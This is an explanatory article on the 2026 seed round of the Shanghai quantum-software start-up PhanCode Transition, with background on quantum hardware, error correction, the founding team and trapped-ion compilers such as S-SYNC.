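# PhanCode Transition's 2026 seed round and its plan to combine quantum computing with AI

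## How quantum computers work and where the machines stand

PhanCode Transition (幻码跃迁), a Shanghai start-up that writes software for quantum computers, announced a seed round of tens of millions of yuan on 14 July 2026, according to China Money Network's *Quantum Startup PhanCode Transition Secures Millions in Seed Funding* (2026). The company plans to build software that runs programs on several kinds of quantum computer, applications for industry, and AI tools that do much of the development work.

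All of this depends on machines that are still small and error-prone, and that differ a great deal from one another.

### Qubits, gates and measurement

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. Physicists write the state of one qubit as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². It also destroys the original state, leaving the qubit as 0 or 1. Measurement never reveals the amplitudes themselves. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of the field, *When AI meets quantum information*, that an experiment yields only samples, and everything else has to be inferred from them. This is why users normally run a quantum program many times.

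A gate is an operation that changes the amplitudes, and a sequence of gates on qubits is a quantum circuit. The Hadamard gate, for instance, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, a state in which 0 and 1 are equally likely. A two-qubit gate can entangle a pair of qubits. Huxiu's *超导量子计算金贻荣：一台量子计算机，60%的成本花在了"测控"上* (2026), a report of a talk by the Beijing physicist Jin Yirong, gives the standard example, a pair in the state (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. Each qubit is equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1, but the two results always differ, so the information is in the relation between the qubits rather than in either one separately.

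Describing n entangled qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which for 300 qubits is more than the number of atoms in the universe. A circuit can put n qubits into a combination of all 2ⁿ inputs and compute on them in one pass, but measurement then returns one of the results at random. This is no better than guessing an input and computing its result on an ordinary computer. Popular accounts often say that a quantum computer tries all answers at once, which is misleading. Fudan University's *Crafting the Keys to Unlock the Quantum Frontier* (2026), an interview with the physicist Li Xiaopeng, uses the similarly misleading image of a machine exploring every path of a maze at once.

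A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. A simple example is applying the Hadamard gate twice to a qubit in state |0⟩. Two routes lead to the outcome 1, one through |0⟩ with amplitude +1/2 and one through |1⟩ with amplitude −1/2. These amplitudes cancel, so measuring the qubit gives 0 with certainty, whereas measuring it after only the first gate would give 0 or 1 with equal probability.

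Doing this on a large scale requires some structure in the problem, and researchers know how to exploit such structure for relatively few problems. Without it, the best possible method is the search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. Grover's algorithm finds one entry among 100 million in about 10,000 steps, while an ordinary search takes 50 million on average. A machine that tried everything at once would need only one step. On a maze with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths and no helpful structure, Grover's algorithm would still take around 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, far too many to run.

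### Four kinds of hardware

PhanCode Transition names four kinds of hardware: superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms and photons.

Superconducting qubits are electrical circuits on a chip cooled to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Their gates are very fast, and Jin considers this the most mature route. But the qubits are fixed in place. On the Chinese chip Zuchongzhi 3.2, which *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes, couplers link 107 qubits only to their neighbours on a square grid. To run a gate between two distant qubits, the compiler, which rewrites a circuit into operations a given machine can carry out, has to insert swaps that bring their states side by side. Each swap normally takes three extra two-qubit gates, which are usually a main source of error.

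In a trapped-ion machine, electric fields hold charged atoms above a chip and lasers perform the gates. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading example, a machine with 98 barium ions built by the company Quantinuum. It moves the ions around so that any two qubits can interact directly, and the compiler needs no chains of swaps. The average error of a two-qubit gate is 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. Moving the ions slows the machine, however. The gate itself takes about 70 microseconds, but the ions first have to travel from a storage ring, pair up and cool down, and the machine processes at most 16 qubits in a batch. Software has to plan these movements, and on Helios it does so while the program runs.

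Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms in arrays of focused laser beams. Trapping large numbers of atoms is comparatively easy, and Li's group has trapped about a thousand and performed one- and two-qubit gates on them. But the traps sometimes lose atoms, even during a calculation, so software has to track which qubits remain.

Photons, the particles of light, hardly interact with their surroundings, which protects the information they carry. They also hardly interact with each other, so two-qubit gates between photons typically succeed only part of the time, and software has to build programs that can tolerate failed gates and lost photons. Jin sees photonic machines mainly as accelerators for particular problems, which might reach customers sooner because they don't have to be general-purpose.

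### Noise and error correction

Gates on all four kinds of machine sometimes fail. A gate's fidelity is roughly the probability that it works correctly. At 99.9% fidelity, the chance that 1,000 gates all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 gates, it is about one in 22,000. A 37% chance of running a million gates without an error would require an error rate of about one in a million per gate. Helios's two-qubit gates fail nearly 800 times in a million.

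Error correction is the proposed solution. It spreads the information of one protected qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so the method relies on checks instead of copies. In every cycle, extra qubits measure whether small groups of data qubits are consistent with one another, without revealing what the data qubits hold. Classical software called a decoder then uses the results to work out which errors have probably occurred.

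More parts also mean more things that can fail. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* that adding qubits removes errors faster than it introduces them if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, while above it a bigger code makes the errors worse.

The strength of an error-correcting code is measured by its distance. A code of distance 2 can detect a single error but not identify the affected qubit, so the user has to discard the run and start again. A code of distance 3 can correct one error, and a code of distance 7 can correct three. Discarding runs works well for short circuits, but in a long computation nearly every run contains an error, and the share of usable runs shrinks exponentially with length.

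A quantum computer is fault-tolerant when it corrects its parts' errors faster than they build up, so that it can compute reliably. It must do this while running gates as well as while storing qubits. Today's best machines are partway there, and published counts of logical qubits are a poor measure of their progress.

### Logical qubits in late 2026

From the 98 ions of Helios, Quantinuum has at different times made 94 logical qubits, 48, and one.

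The first two figures come from *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (Dasu, DeCross and colleagues, 2026). The 94 logical qubits use an "iceberg" code, which needs only two extra physical qubits however many logical qubits it protects. It has distance 2, so it detects errors but cannot correct them. For the 48 logical qubits, the team nested one iceberg code inside another, using 80 ions to hold the data and 18 to check for errors. This code has distance 4, so it can correct one error. It also detects some double errors that it cannot correct, and the team discards the runs where these occur.

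The 48 logical qubits had low error rates, but for now they are suited only to short computations. The team saw no logical error in 5,000 runs for each of the two kinds of starting state, which puts the error per logical qubit per cycle below about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Only 62% of runs survived a cycle, though, and the team discarded the rest. If that rate held, fewer than 1% of runs would be left after ten cycles. Dasu and colleagues reasonably object to treating such discarding as a dead end, since below the threshold the discarded share falls as the distance grows. On smaller codes with four logical qubits, going from distance 2 to distance 4 raised the surviving share per cycle from 94.5% to 97.2%.

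Lavasani and colleagues reported the single logical qubit in October 2026, using 73 ions. They used codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, and each step up cut the error about twelvefold. At distance 7 they counted three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, an error of about 5 in a million per cycle. With so few failures, the uncertainty is wide, roughly 3 to 9 in a million. The 99.9995% figure in the coverage, which Ivezic (2026) examines in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, comes from this result. It is the chance that a stored qubit survives one cycle of checks, not the fidelity of a gate.

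For gates between two logical qubits, Lavasani and colleagues had to reduce the distance to 5 because two distance-7 blocks do not fit on the machine. The error was about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per operation. These were also only Clifford gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A general program needs at least one non-Clifford gate, usually the T gate, which is harder to protect. Ivezic says the remaining constraint is speed.

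A month earlier, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) had tested a compromise on Helios, described in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*. They encoded two logical qubits in a block and reported an error rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per logical qubit per cycle. Their target for early fault-tolerant computing is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. Error rates are now close to the upper end of that range for a single stored qubit, but not for dozens of qubits working together.

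On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on 70 logical qubits, with 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. They called it quantum advantage, meaning that a quantum computer does a stated task better than the best known classical method. At 99.9% gate fidelity, an unprotected circuit of that size would run without errors about 9% of the time. The task was to draw samples from the output of a scrambled circuit, which is a benchmark with no practical use. The machine took about 15 minutes, and IBM said that leading classical methods would take infeasibly long.

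That held for a few weeks, until Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) noticed, in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, that the qubits formed an open line. Following the state of 70 qubits forward in time means handling up to 2⁷⁰ numbers. They swept along the line instead and never needed more than 2³⁵ numbers in one piece. On 256 Nvidia H100 processors, they computed the exact probabilities behind all 2,051 published samples in 37.3 minutes. They project that a workload matched to the quantum machine's fidelity would take 10.6 minutes, less than the quantum computer took. Their results were also consistent with IBM's own estimate of the machine's fidelity, which supports the experiment itself.

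The IBM and Chicago team then closed the line into a ring. The revised version of their paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), describes a circuit with 64 logical qubits encoded in 76 physical ones and 314 T gates, which Manabe and colleagues judge to be out of reach for their exact method. The claim of quantum advantage therefore stands for now, but for a smaller circuit than in the July announcement. In both versions the code detects errors but doesn't correct them, so the team discards the runs with detected errors. In the remaining runs, the effective gate error is about tenfold lower. Discarding runs is acceptable for a sampling benchmark but would make a long calculation impractical.

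Actual error correction on IBM hardware is at an earlier stage. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that on an IBM Nighthawk chip, the error of a stored logical qubit fell as the code distance grew. The surface code suits such chips because it needs links only between neighbouring qubits. Quantinuum's *Skinny Logic* (2026) page also reports a comparison by the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, in which the effective error of Helios on error-correction circuits was 8 to 13 times lower than that of superconducting machines. The study is independent, but this summary of it comes from Quantinuum, which makes Helios.

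In neutral-atom machines, too, a high count of logical qubits doesn't necessarily mean that errors are being corrected. The American company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but Ivezic's *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026) points out that the code has distance 2, which means it can detect a single error but not correct it. Atom Computing has no comparable count, but it has run repeated rounds of correction in which errors fell as it added physical qubits, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026). Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab have proposed four conditions that a logical qubit should meet to count as scalable, and Ivezic's *Scalable Logical Qubits* (2026) tests ten studies against them.

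In China, the Zuchongzhi series of superconducting chips has the strongest published record. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) cites the team's 2025 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, which reported error correction below the surface code's threshold. Logical gates at distance 3, including the two-qubit CNOT, followed on Zuchongzhi 3.2 in July 2026. A distance-3 surface-code qubit takes 17 physical qubits, so the chip has room for at most six, each able to correct a single error per cycle.

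The machines that Chinese developers can reach over the internet are noisier. Jin's institute in Beijing has four machines of about 100 qubits each on its cloud service, which has some 5,000 registered users and has completed more than 9 million tasks. Jin, whose company sells control electronics for such machines, expects error-corrected qubits to be usable for real work in about five years. Until then, he says, developers have to design algorithms from the start for hardware that makes mistakes.

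## The seed round, the investors and the founding team

PhanCode Transition wants to write software for machines in this state. The July 2026 round is the first funding it has announced. Its Chinese name combines 幻码, roughly "phantom code", with 跃迁, the physics term for an atom's transition between energy levels.

投中网's *幻码跃迁完成数千万元种子轮融资* (2026), a notice on a Chinese venture-capital news site, reports that the L2F fund (光源创业者基金) led the round. The venture investors Yunqi Capital (云启资本) and Xiaomiao Langcheng (小苗朗程) also took part. L2F belongs to Lighthouse Capital (光源资本), which started as a financial adviser to Chinese technology companies and is also PhanCode Transition's incubator.

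### The money

The company gave the sum only as 数千万元, "several tens of millions of yuan", a stock phrase in Chinese funding news that can mean anything from about 20 million to just under 100 million yuan. ChinaTechNews' *Shanghai Quantum Startup Taiyi Quantum Raises $140 Million to Build Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2026) converts 1 billion yuan to $140 million. At that October rate, PhanCode Transition raised between about $3 million and $14 million. The July rate may have differed a little, but the uncertainty in the sum is much larger. Even the top of the range is less than a tenth of what Taiyi, a Shanghai hardware company, raised within eight months of its founding.

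A seed round is usually a start-up's first money from professional investors. They buy shares before the company has much of a product or any revenue, so they base their decision mostly on the people and the plan. In a software company, most of the money goes on salaries. If PhanCode Transition had 20 employees, each costing 600,000 yuan a year (hypothetical figures), it would spend 12 million yuan a year on staff. At that rate, 20 million yuan would last 20 months and 90 million would last seven and a half years. Jin Yirong expects usable error-corrected qubits to take about five years. With a sum near the bottom of the range, the company would have to earn money from today's noisy machines or raise more well before then.

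The valuation is also undisclosed, and outsiders can't calculate it without knowing the size of the investors' stake. Paying 30 million yuan for 10% of a company values it at 300 million yuan, including the new investment, while paying the same sum for 25% values it at only 120 million. The figure matters because prices in the field were already a worry. A month before the round, 投资界's *今年量子估值涨太快* (2026) reported on an investors' conference under a headline that means "quantum valuations have risen too fast this year".

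The company lists four uses for the money:

- building its core team
- developing a full stack of quantum software
- research on quantum AI
- building an industry "ecosystem" across different kinds of quantum computer

The notice doesn't list an amount for each. The first three are mostly the same expense, since the core team will presumably do the research and write the software. The "ecosystem" is vaguer. For a company with software for several kinds of machine, it would normally mean agreements with hardware makers for access to their machines, and with outside developers who use its tools.

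### Lighthouse as incubator and investor

An incubator helps set up a company. It may bring the founders together, find people for missing roles, work on the business plan and introduce other investors, often in return for shares. The lead investor in a funding round negotiates the price, which the other investors usually accept.

Lighthouse's investment is weaker evidence that PhanCode Transition was worth the price than an outside lead investor's would be, because Lighthouse had already put work into incubating the company. If it also held shares from the incubation, it had an interest in a high valuation. The terms of the incubation are not public, so the strength of any such interest is unclear.

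There is nothing improper about this, and an incubator that has seen the founders at work should know more about them than a firm that has met them a few times. Yunqi and Xiaomiao Langcheng, which did not incubate the company, also invested. Their decision is probably better independent evidence than Lighthouse's, though the size of their investments and their reasons are not public.

Lighthouse's double role also affects what outsiders can learn about PhanCode, because Lighthouse wrote the fullest account of the round and has a financial interest in the company's success. The account appeared on 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site that also carries material from companies.

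### The plan

In 投中网's notice, PhanCode Transition describes itself as a provider of "domestic" (国产) system-level quantum software and application solutions. It plans to combine an underlying software stack, algorithm applications on top of it, and AI-driven tools for research and development.

The underlying stack is the software between a user's program and the hardware. It includes the compiler, and on an error-corrected machine it would also have to work with the decoder. The company says it wants this layer to support fault-tolerant operation and large-scale deployment. Every machine available today needs a compiler, but none needs the complete version of this software.

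The applications are programs for particular industries. 吴 (2026), in *幻码跃迁获数千万元种子轮融资，聚焦量子计算与AI融合创新谋发展*, mentions finance, medicine and materials, and says the company has begun developing solutions focused on quantum machine learning and combinatorial optimisation. Quantum machine learning runs part of a model or its computation on a quantum computer. Combinatorial optimisation finds the best choice among a huge number of combinations, such as the best set of investments within a budget.

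The third part is an "agent platform". An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as code, simulators and checkers. The agents would do much of the work of designing quantum programs, which now requires specialists.

A bank that wants to choose 50 investments out of 500 might use all three parts. An agent turns the request into a mathematical problem and proposes a quantum circuit. It then calculates how many qubits and how much time the program would need (a resource estimate) and compares the result with the best ordinary method. If the quantum version looks worthwhile, the compiler adapts the circuit to one of the available machines. The software then checks the answer and returns it.

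The company describes the result as computing power that industry can "call, evaluate and verify" (可调用、可评估、可验证). The notice doesn't define these words, but they fit the example of the bank, which can reach the quantum computer through ordinary software, find out beforehand whether using it makes sense, and check the results. An honest evaluation against ordinary methods will often show that the customer is better off without a quantum computer, at least with current machines. A company that sells quantum applications has a reason to favor them, so it matters who does the evaluation and which ordinary method they use for comparison.

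### Wang Xin and Paddle Quantum

The company has two chief scientists, Wang Xin and Liu Jinguo. Yao Hongshun is chief executive and Zhu Chenghong is chief architect.

Wang's career is the easiest to check. HKUST(GZ), the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, lists him as an associate professor of artificial intelligence. He received his doctorate from the University of Technology Sydney in 2018 and then spent a year as a research fellow at the University of Maryland. He was also a staff researcher and technical lead at the Institute for Quantum Computing of Baidu, the Chinese search-engine company, and is an editor of the journal *Quantum*. His university profile doesn't mention PhanCode Transition, but it is undated and may be older than the company. If Wang still holds the university post, he presumably gives the start-up only part of his time.

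Sources differ on how many papers he has published, but he is an established researcher by any of their counts. According to the Lighthouse text, he has published more than 100, while the university says over 50 in leading journals and conferences. His entry in a database of computer-science authors, *Xin Wang*, lists at least 73 between 2015 and 2026. These figures can all be right, because the university counts only leading venues and may not have updated its page, and the database may miss some physics papers.

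The university also credits him with nearly 100 patent applications, about 50 of them granted. In China, as in most countries, the rights to an invention made as part of a job normally belong to the employer. Baidu therefore probably owned many of these patents, at least at first, which limits their value to the start-up.

At Baidu, Wang led the development of Paddle Quantum, a Python library for quantum machine learning that came out in 2020. It builds on PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software for training neural networks, and applies the same training method to quantum circuits. The user writes a circuit in which some gates have adjustable angles. The library simulates the circuit on an ordinary computer, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates how that error would change with each angle, and adjusts the angles slightly. It repeats this many times.

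Rotating a single qubit by an angle θ turns |0⟩ into a state that gives 1 with probability sin²(θ/2). Suppose the goal is a circuit that always gives 1. At θ = 1 radian, the probability is about 23% and its slope, (sin θ)/2, is about 0.42. Because the slope is positive, the library increases θ, and it continues until θ is close to π, where the probability is 1 and the slope is zero. The procedure is the same for larger circuits, which may have hundreds of angles.

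### What became of Baidu's quantum unit

Physics World's *Baidu and Alibaba plan to quit quantum computing research* (2024) reports that Baidu was giving up its quantum computing division and donating the entire research facility to the government-run Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. Baidu had set up the division in early 2018 and wanted it to become one of the world's leading quantum computing institutions within five years. Its chosen areas included quantum AI and algorithms, which are also central to PhanCode Transition's plan.

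Shortly before, in November 2023, Alibaba had announced that it would wind down its own quantum laboratory as part of a wider restructuring, according to Reuters' *Baidu to donate quantum computing lab, equipment to Beijing institute*. The laboratory and its equipment went to Zhejiang University.

There is little evidence that Baidu tried the same idea and found that it didn't work. Quantum Computing Report notes that Baidu gave no reason for its decision, and suggests that the company may have wanted to put more resources into AI, which would bring quicker returns. That would mean quantum software was a poor use of Baidu's money at the time, not that it could never be useful. The decision is still a warning about timing, because Baidu could afford to wait far longer for returns than a start-up with a seed round.

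Baidu's choice of the Beijing academy was less surprising, since the two had already launched an alliance in March 2023 to make it easier to license each other's quantum patents, as Jiang points out in *Chinese search engine giant Baidu to donate quantum computing facility*. When Baidu announced the donation, Quantum Computing Report wrote that nobody knew whether the facility's researchers would move to the academy or go elsewhere. At least two people who had worked at the facility, Wang and Yao, are now at PhanCode Transition.

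### Liu Jinguo and Yao.jl

Liu previously worked at Harvard and at QuEra, a Boston company that builds neutral-atom quantum computers. A 2022 paper in *Science* that he co-wrote supports this. In it, Harvard and QuEra researchers tried solving optimisation problems with an array of atoms.

He is also one of the original developers of Yao.jl, an open-source package for designing and simulating quantum circuits in the programming language Julia. He and three colleagues described it in *Quantum* in 2020. The name comes from 幺正, Chinese for "unitary", a mathematical property of all quantum gates. The package is not named after the chief executive, Yao Hongshun, though his surname is also written 幺.

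Like Paddle Quantum, Yao.jl can train circuits with adjustable angles, and its method saves memory. Simulating 25 qubits means storing 2²⁵ amplitudes, which take about half a gigabyte. To calculate how the error depends on each angle, the software needs the state of the qubits at every step of the circuit. Saving all these states for a circuit of 1,000 gates would take more than 500 gigabytes. Because quantum gates are reversible, Yao.jl can keep only the final state and run the circuit backwards, recomputing each earlier state when it is needed. It therefore needs enough memory for only a few states.

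Simulating a general 50-qubit state would take about 18 million gigabytes of memory, so packages like these are useful mainly for designing and testing small circuits.

Paddle Quantum and Yao.jl are good evidence that Wang and Liu can lead development of quantum software that other people use. They are weaker evidence for the company's product, because both are open source and competitors can use them too. They also deal mainly with writing and simulating circuits, whereas the first part of the plan is about running circuits on several kinds of real machine. The team's compiler papers are more relevant to that part.

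### Yao Hongshun, Zhu Chenghong and the wider team

Less is on record about the two people who will presumably run the company day to day. Zhu has worked with Wang on compilers, which suits the job of chief architect. Yao worked at Baidu's quantum institute. According to the Lighthouse text, Yao took part in work on the core modules of Paddle Quantum, but 吴 writes that Yao led that work (主导).

The two versions could both be true, since a person can lead work on one module of a project that someone else leads. HKUST(GZ) clearly states that Wang led the whole project. "Took part" is the safer description, because Lighthouse chose this more modest wording even though it has every reason to present the chief executive favorably.

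吴 also says Yao was among the first researchers in China to implement algorithms on a self-developed superconducting quantum computer. This probably refers to Qian Shi, a 10-qubit machine that Baidu unveiled in 2022, but 吴 doesn't name a machine, date or algorithm, so the claim can't be tested.

吴 says the wider team includes people from QuEra, Harvard and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with experience of superconducting and neutral-atom machines. No one with a background in trapped ions or photons, which are also in the company's plan, appears in the account.

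### How reliable the coverage is

Several outlets reported the round, but their reports are not independent. 钛媒体's *幻码跃迁完成数千万元种子轮融资*, published on the evening of 14 July, repeats 投中网's sentences on the investors and the use of the money word for word, evidently because both copied the announcement. There is little English coverage beyond a short notice from China Money Network, most of which is behind a paywall.

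吴's article appeared on the news site ITBear on 15 July. By then the site had carried at least three versions of the story under nearly the same headline. Most of this version's differences from the earlier notices flatter the company. 投中网 writes that PhanCode Transition "is committed to" building its software, while 吴 writes that it has already formed technical capabilities along the whole chain, from optimising algorithms to adapting them to hardware and providing solutions for industry. 吴 cites no product or test result to support this. 吴 also calls Lighthouse the "exclusive" incubator and omits research on quantum AI from the list of uses for the money, although the headline is about combining quantum computing with AI. These changes look like mistakes from a hurried rewrite, and the article deserves little weight where it goes beyond the announcement.

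The announcement is reliable on whether the round happened and who invested, because the company and its investors know this and have little reason to invent it. It is much weaker evidence of how far the technology has come, and even the Lighthouse text names no customer or hardware partner. That is normal at the seed stage, but a hardware partner would have been worth mentioning, because a company that promises to run programs on four kinds of machine needs access to them.

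No news of a product, a customer or further funding appears to have come out between mid-July and early December 2026. Five months is a short time for a new software company, so this is not a bad sign in itself.

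## Software that fits a program to a quantum machine

PhanCode Transition has not published a description of its compiler. The best guide to what it might build is the academic work of Zhu Chenghong, its chief architect, and Wang Xin, one of its chief scientists. In 2024 and 2025 they and their colleagues published a survey of quantum compilers and three compilers of their own. All three are for trapped-ion machines. The news reports mention nobody on the team with experience of that hardware, and this work partly fills that gap.

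### One circuit from program to result

*Quantum Compiler Design for Qubit Mapping and Routing* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides a compiler's work into translating a program into gates, simplifying the result, and fitting it to a particular machine. A small circuit with four qubits, A, B, C and D, can illustrate all three steps. It applies CNOT gates, which flip one qubit if the other is 1, first to the pairs A–B and C–D, then to B–C and A–D.

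Every machine has a small set of native gates. Many neutral-atom machines and superconducting chips have a CZ gate, which reverses the sign of the amplitude when both qubits are 1. The compiler can build a CNOT from a CZ by adding a Hadamard gate to one qubit before and after it. The native two-qubit gates of trapped-ion machines also need only extra single-qubit gates to make a CNOT. The circuit still has four two-qubit gates on any of these machines, and the extra gates add little time or error. On some ion machines, one type of single-qubit rotation takes no time and causes no error, as Schmid, Eisinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *From QCCD Trapped-Ion Hardware to Quantum Compilers*. Software records the angle and adjusts later gates to match.

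Next, the compiler removes gates that cancel out. For example, translation often leaves two Hadamard gates in a row on the same qubit, which together do nothing.

So far the compiler has needed to know little about the machine's layout. Now suppose the machine is a superconducting chip with four qubits in a line, where gates work only between neighbours. If the compiler places the program's qubits in the order A-B-C-D, the first three gates can run right away, but A and D are at opposite ends.

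Bringing A next to D takes two SWAP gates of three CNOTs each, so seven two-qubit gates replace one. If each gate has 99.9% fidelity, the chance of success falls from 99.9% to 0.999⁷, or about 99.3%. The loss compounds over a longer program. If every gate in a 1,000-gate program needed two SWAPs, the machine would have to perform 7,000 gates, and the chance of a run without errors would fall from about 37% to 0.09%, or about one run in 1,100.

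A good compiler can often avoid some of the extra gates. If the qubits start in the order A-B-D-C, the gates A–B and C–D still run between neighbours. A single SWAP of B and D then gives A-D-B-C, which puts A next to D and B next to C. The circuit takes seven two-qubit gates rather than ten, even though the starting order separates B and C.

With four qubits, this is easy to find by hand. For large circuits, finding the smallest number of SWAPs is an NP-hard problem, and the known exact methods can take exponentially long. Most compilers therefore use heuristics, or rules of thumb. They record which gates have to wait for which others, schedule every gate that is ready and has its qubits side by side, and insert a SWAP when no such gate remains. They choose the SWAP based on the gates that are waiting and usually a few that come later.

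SABRE, a method reused in several later compilers, finds a starting order for the qubits by compiling the circuit forwards and then backwards. The backward run ends at the circuit's first gates, so it leaves the qubits in an order that suits those gates. Other compilers look for SWAPs that add fewer gates. If a SWAP directly follows a CNOT on the same pair of qubits, two of the four CNOTs cancel, so the SWAP adds one gate instead of three.

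The compiler also has to schedule the gates. In the order A-B-C-D, one SWAP can move A inwards while another moves D inwards, so the two take no longer than one. Saving time matters because qubits gradually lose their states. According to the survey by Zhu and colleagues, a typical superconducting qubit keeps its state for about 300 microseconds and its gates take up to 100 nanoseconds, so about 3,000 of the slower gates can run in a row. A neutral atom keeps its state for about 40 seconds, long enough for 8 million gates of 5 microseconds each. But on a chip, gates that run at the same time on nearby qubits disturb each other, so it can be better to run some of them one after another.

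Finally, control software turns the gates into pulses and runs the circuit many times. SWAPs have moved the qubits' states, so the software must also track where A, B, C and D ended up, or it will assign the measurement results to the wrong qubits.

Developers compare compilers by running them on a set of standard circuits. They count gates and measure how long compilation takes, and they often estimate the chance that the compiled program succeeds. Schmid and colleagues use the formula

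P = exp(−t_idle/T_eff) × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ,

where the F's are the fidelities of all the operations, t_idle is the total time that qubits spend waiting, and T_eff describes how quickly waiting qubits lose their states. T_eff has to come from measurements on the actual machine. A compiler company without access to the machine can count SWAPs, but it can't reliably say how often a customer's program will work.

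### Routing on chips, ions and atoms

The survey covers superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms, but not photons, the fourth kind of hardware that PhanCode Transition names.

On trapped ions, the four-qubit circuit needs no SWAPs if all the ions share a trap, because any two of them can interact. A single trap doesn't work for large numbers of ions. In simulations by Murali and colleagues that the survey describes, going from 20 to 35 ions per trap tripled the error rate. Larger machines therefore spread the ions over several traps or zones and move them between these, which is called shuttling. The machine splits an ion from its group, moves it and merges it into another group. The ion keeps its stored state on the way, but the movement heats it, which makes later gates less accurate.

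Neutral-atom machines can also move their qubits. Some atoms stay in fixed traps, while a grid of movable traps carries the others. The movable rows and columns can't cross, so atoms can't overtake each other within the grid, and atoms in the same row have to move up or down together. In a common design, a laser illuminates the whole area and applies a gate to every pair of atoms within range of each other, so the compiler has to keep atoms apart unless the program calls for a gate between them. Newer designs have a separate storage zone for this reason.

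A SWAP is still possible on neutral atoms, but one decomposition in the survey takes three CZ gates and 18 single-qubit operations. Moving the atoms usually gives better results, but it takes time. Experimenters have moved entangled atoms without measurable damage at up to 0.55 micrometres per microsecond. At that speed, moving an atom 100 micrometres takes about 180 microseconds, at least 36 times as long as a gate.

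When a trap loses an atom, the software can reload the atoms, recompile the program for the remaining ones, or patch the existing program to avoid the empty trap. Patching is fastest, so it allows more runs in the same time.

Even two machines of the same kind can need quite different routing. Schmid and colleagues compiled random circuits for ions in a line and for ions on a grid. The amount of routing grew roughly with the cube of the number of qubits on the line and with the square on the grid, so doubling the qubits multiplied it by about eight on the line and four on the grid. Ions in a line can pass each other only by changing places, while ions on a grid can go around. The comparison doesn't cleanly test the hardware, though, because the team used a different compiler for each layout and measured routing in SWAPs on the line and in moves through junctions on the grid.

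### How S-SYNC moves ions

In *S-SYNC* (2025), Zhu, Wu and colleagues present a compiler for ion machines with several traps. Its main idea is to describe the movement of ions in a way that lets the compiler use methods similar to those for fixed chips.

A superconducting chip has a fixed map of which qubits are neighbours, but an ion machine's map changes whenever an ion moves to another trap. An ion can leave a trap only from the edge, so an ion in the middle first has to change places with others, usually through SWAP gates. A full trap also can't take in another ion, so earlier compilers kept one or two places in each trap permanently free, which wasted space.

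S-SYNC maps the places that can hold ions instead of the ions themselves. Each place is a node in the map, even when it is empty. When an ion moves into an empty place, the compiler treats the move as an exchange between the ion and the empty space. The map stays fixed because the places never move.

Each link in the map has a weight, which stands for the cost of an exchange. For neighbouring places in a trap, the weight is 0.001. For a path between traps it is 1, plus 1 for every junction on the way. S-SYNC can then describe everything the machine does to bring two ions together as a "generic swap" between two nodes:

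- If both nodes hold ions in the same trap, the exchange is a SWAP gate.
- If an ion and an empty place are neighbours in a trap, the ion just shifts along, which needs no gate.
- If the nodes are in different traps, one of them must be empty, and the exchange is a shuttle.

Suppose one trap holds A, B and an empty place, in that order, and the next trap holds an empty place, C and D. A path joins the two empty ends. To run a gate between A and D, the machine can swap A with B, shift A into the empty place at the edge and shuttle it to the other trap. The swap and the shift each have a weight of 0.001 and the shuttle has a weight of 1, for a total of 1.002.

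S-SYNC searches in a loop, first running all gates whose ions are already in the same trap. When no such gates remain, it lists all possible generic swaps and scores each one. The score depends on how far apart the ions of a waiting gate would be after the swap, measured along the path that takes the least effort, and on the effort of the swap itself. S-SYNC adds a penalty for every trap without an empty place, because full traps can block the way. It also slightly penalises moving the same ions again soon, which would often undo earlier work. It then carries out the swap with the lowest score and repeats the loop. To stay fast, the search looks only a short distance ahead, so it can miss the best solution.

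Zhu and colleagues tested S-SYNC on circuits with 24 to 66 qubits and 64 to 13,536 two-qubit gates. These included an adder, the quantum Fourier transform (a building block of many algorithms) and circuits for optimisation and quantum machine learning. They compared it with the 2020 compiler by Murali and colleagues and a 2024 method by Dai and colleagues. On average, S-SYNC cut the number of shuttles by a factor of 3.69 and raised the success rate by a factor of 1.73.

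The results behind these averages vary widely by program. For the adder, S-SYNC cut the shuttles by up to 90.2%, or about tenfold, and the success rate rose 2.3 times. For the quantum Fourier transform, it cut them by only 10.9% on average, a factor of about 1.1 compared with the overall average of 3.69. In some layouts, the success rate of the 64-qubit version fell slightly. A customer whose program resembles the Fourier transform would gain little from S-SYNC.

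Reducing the number of shuttles can also make a program less reliable. One way to reduce them is to pack many ions into the same trap, but this slows the gates. The type of gate the team used for its main comparison takes about 106 microseconds in a trap with 12 ions and 239 microseconds in one with 22. When the team tested different starting arrangements, packing ions together required fewer shuttles than spreading them evenly but had a lower success rate. The best results typically came with 10 to 15 ions per trap.

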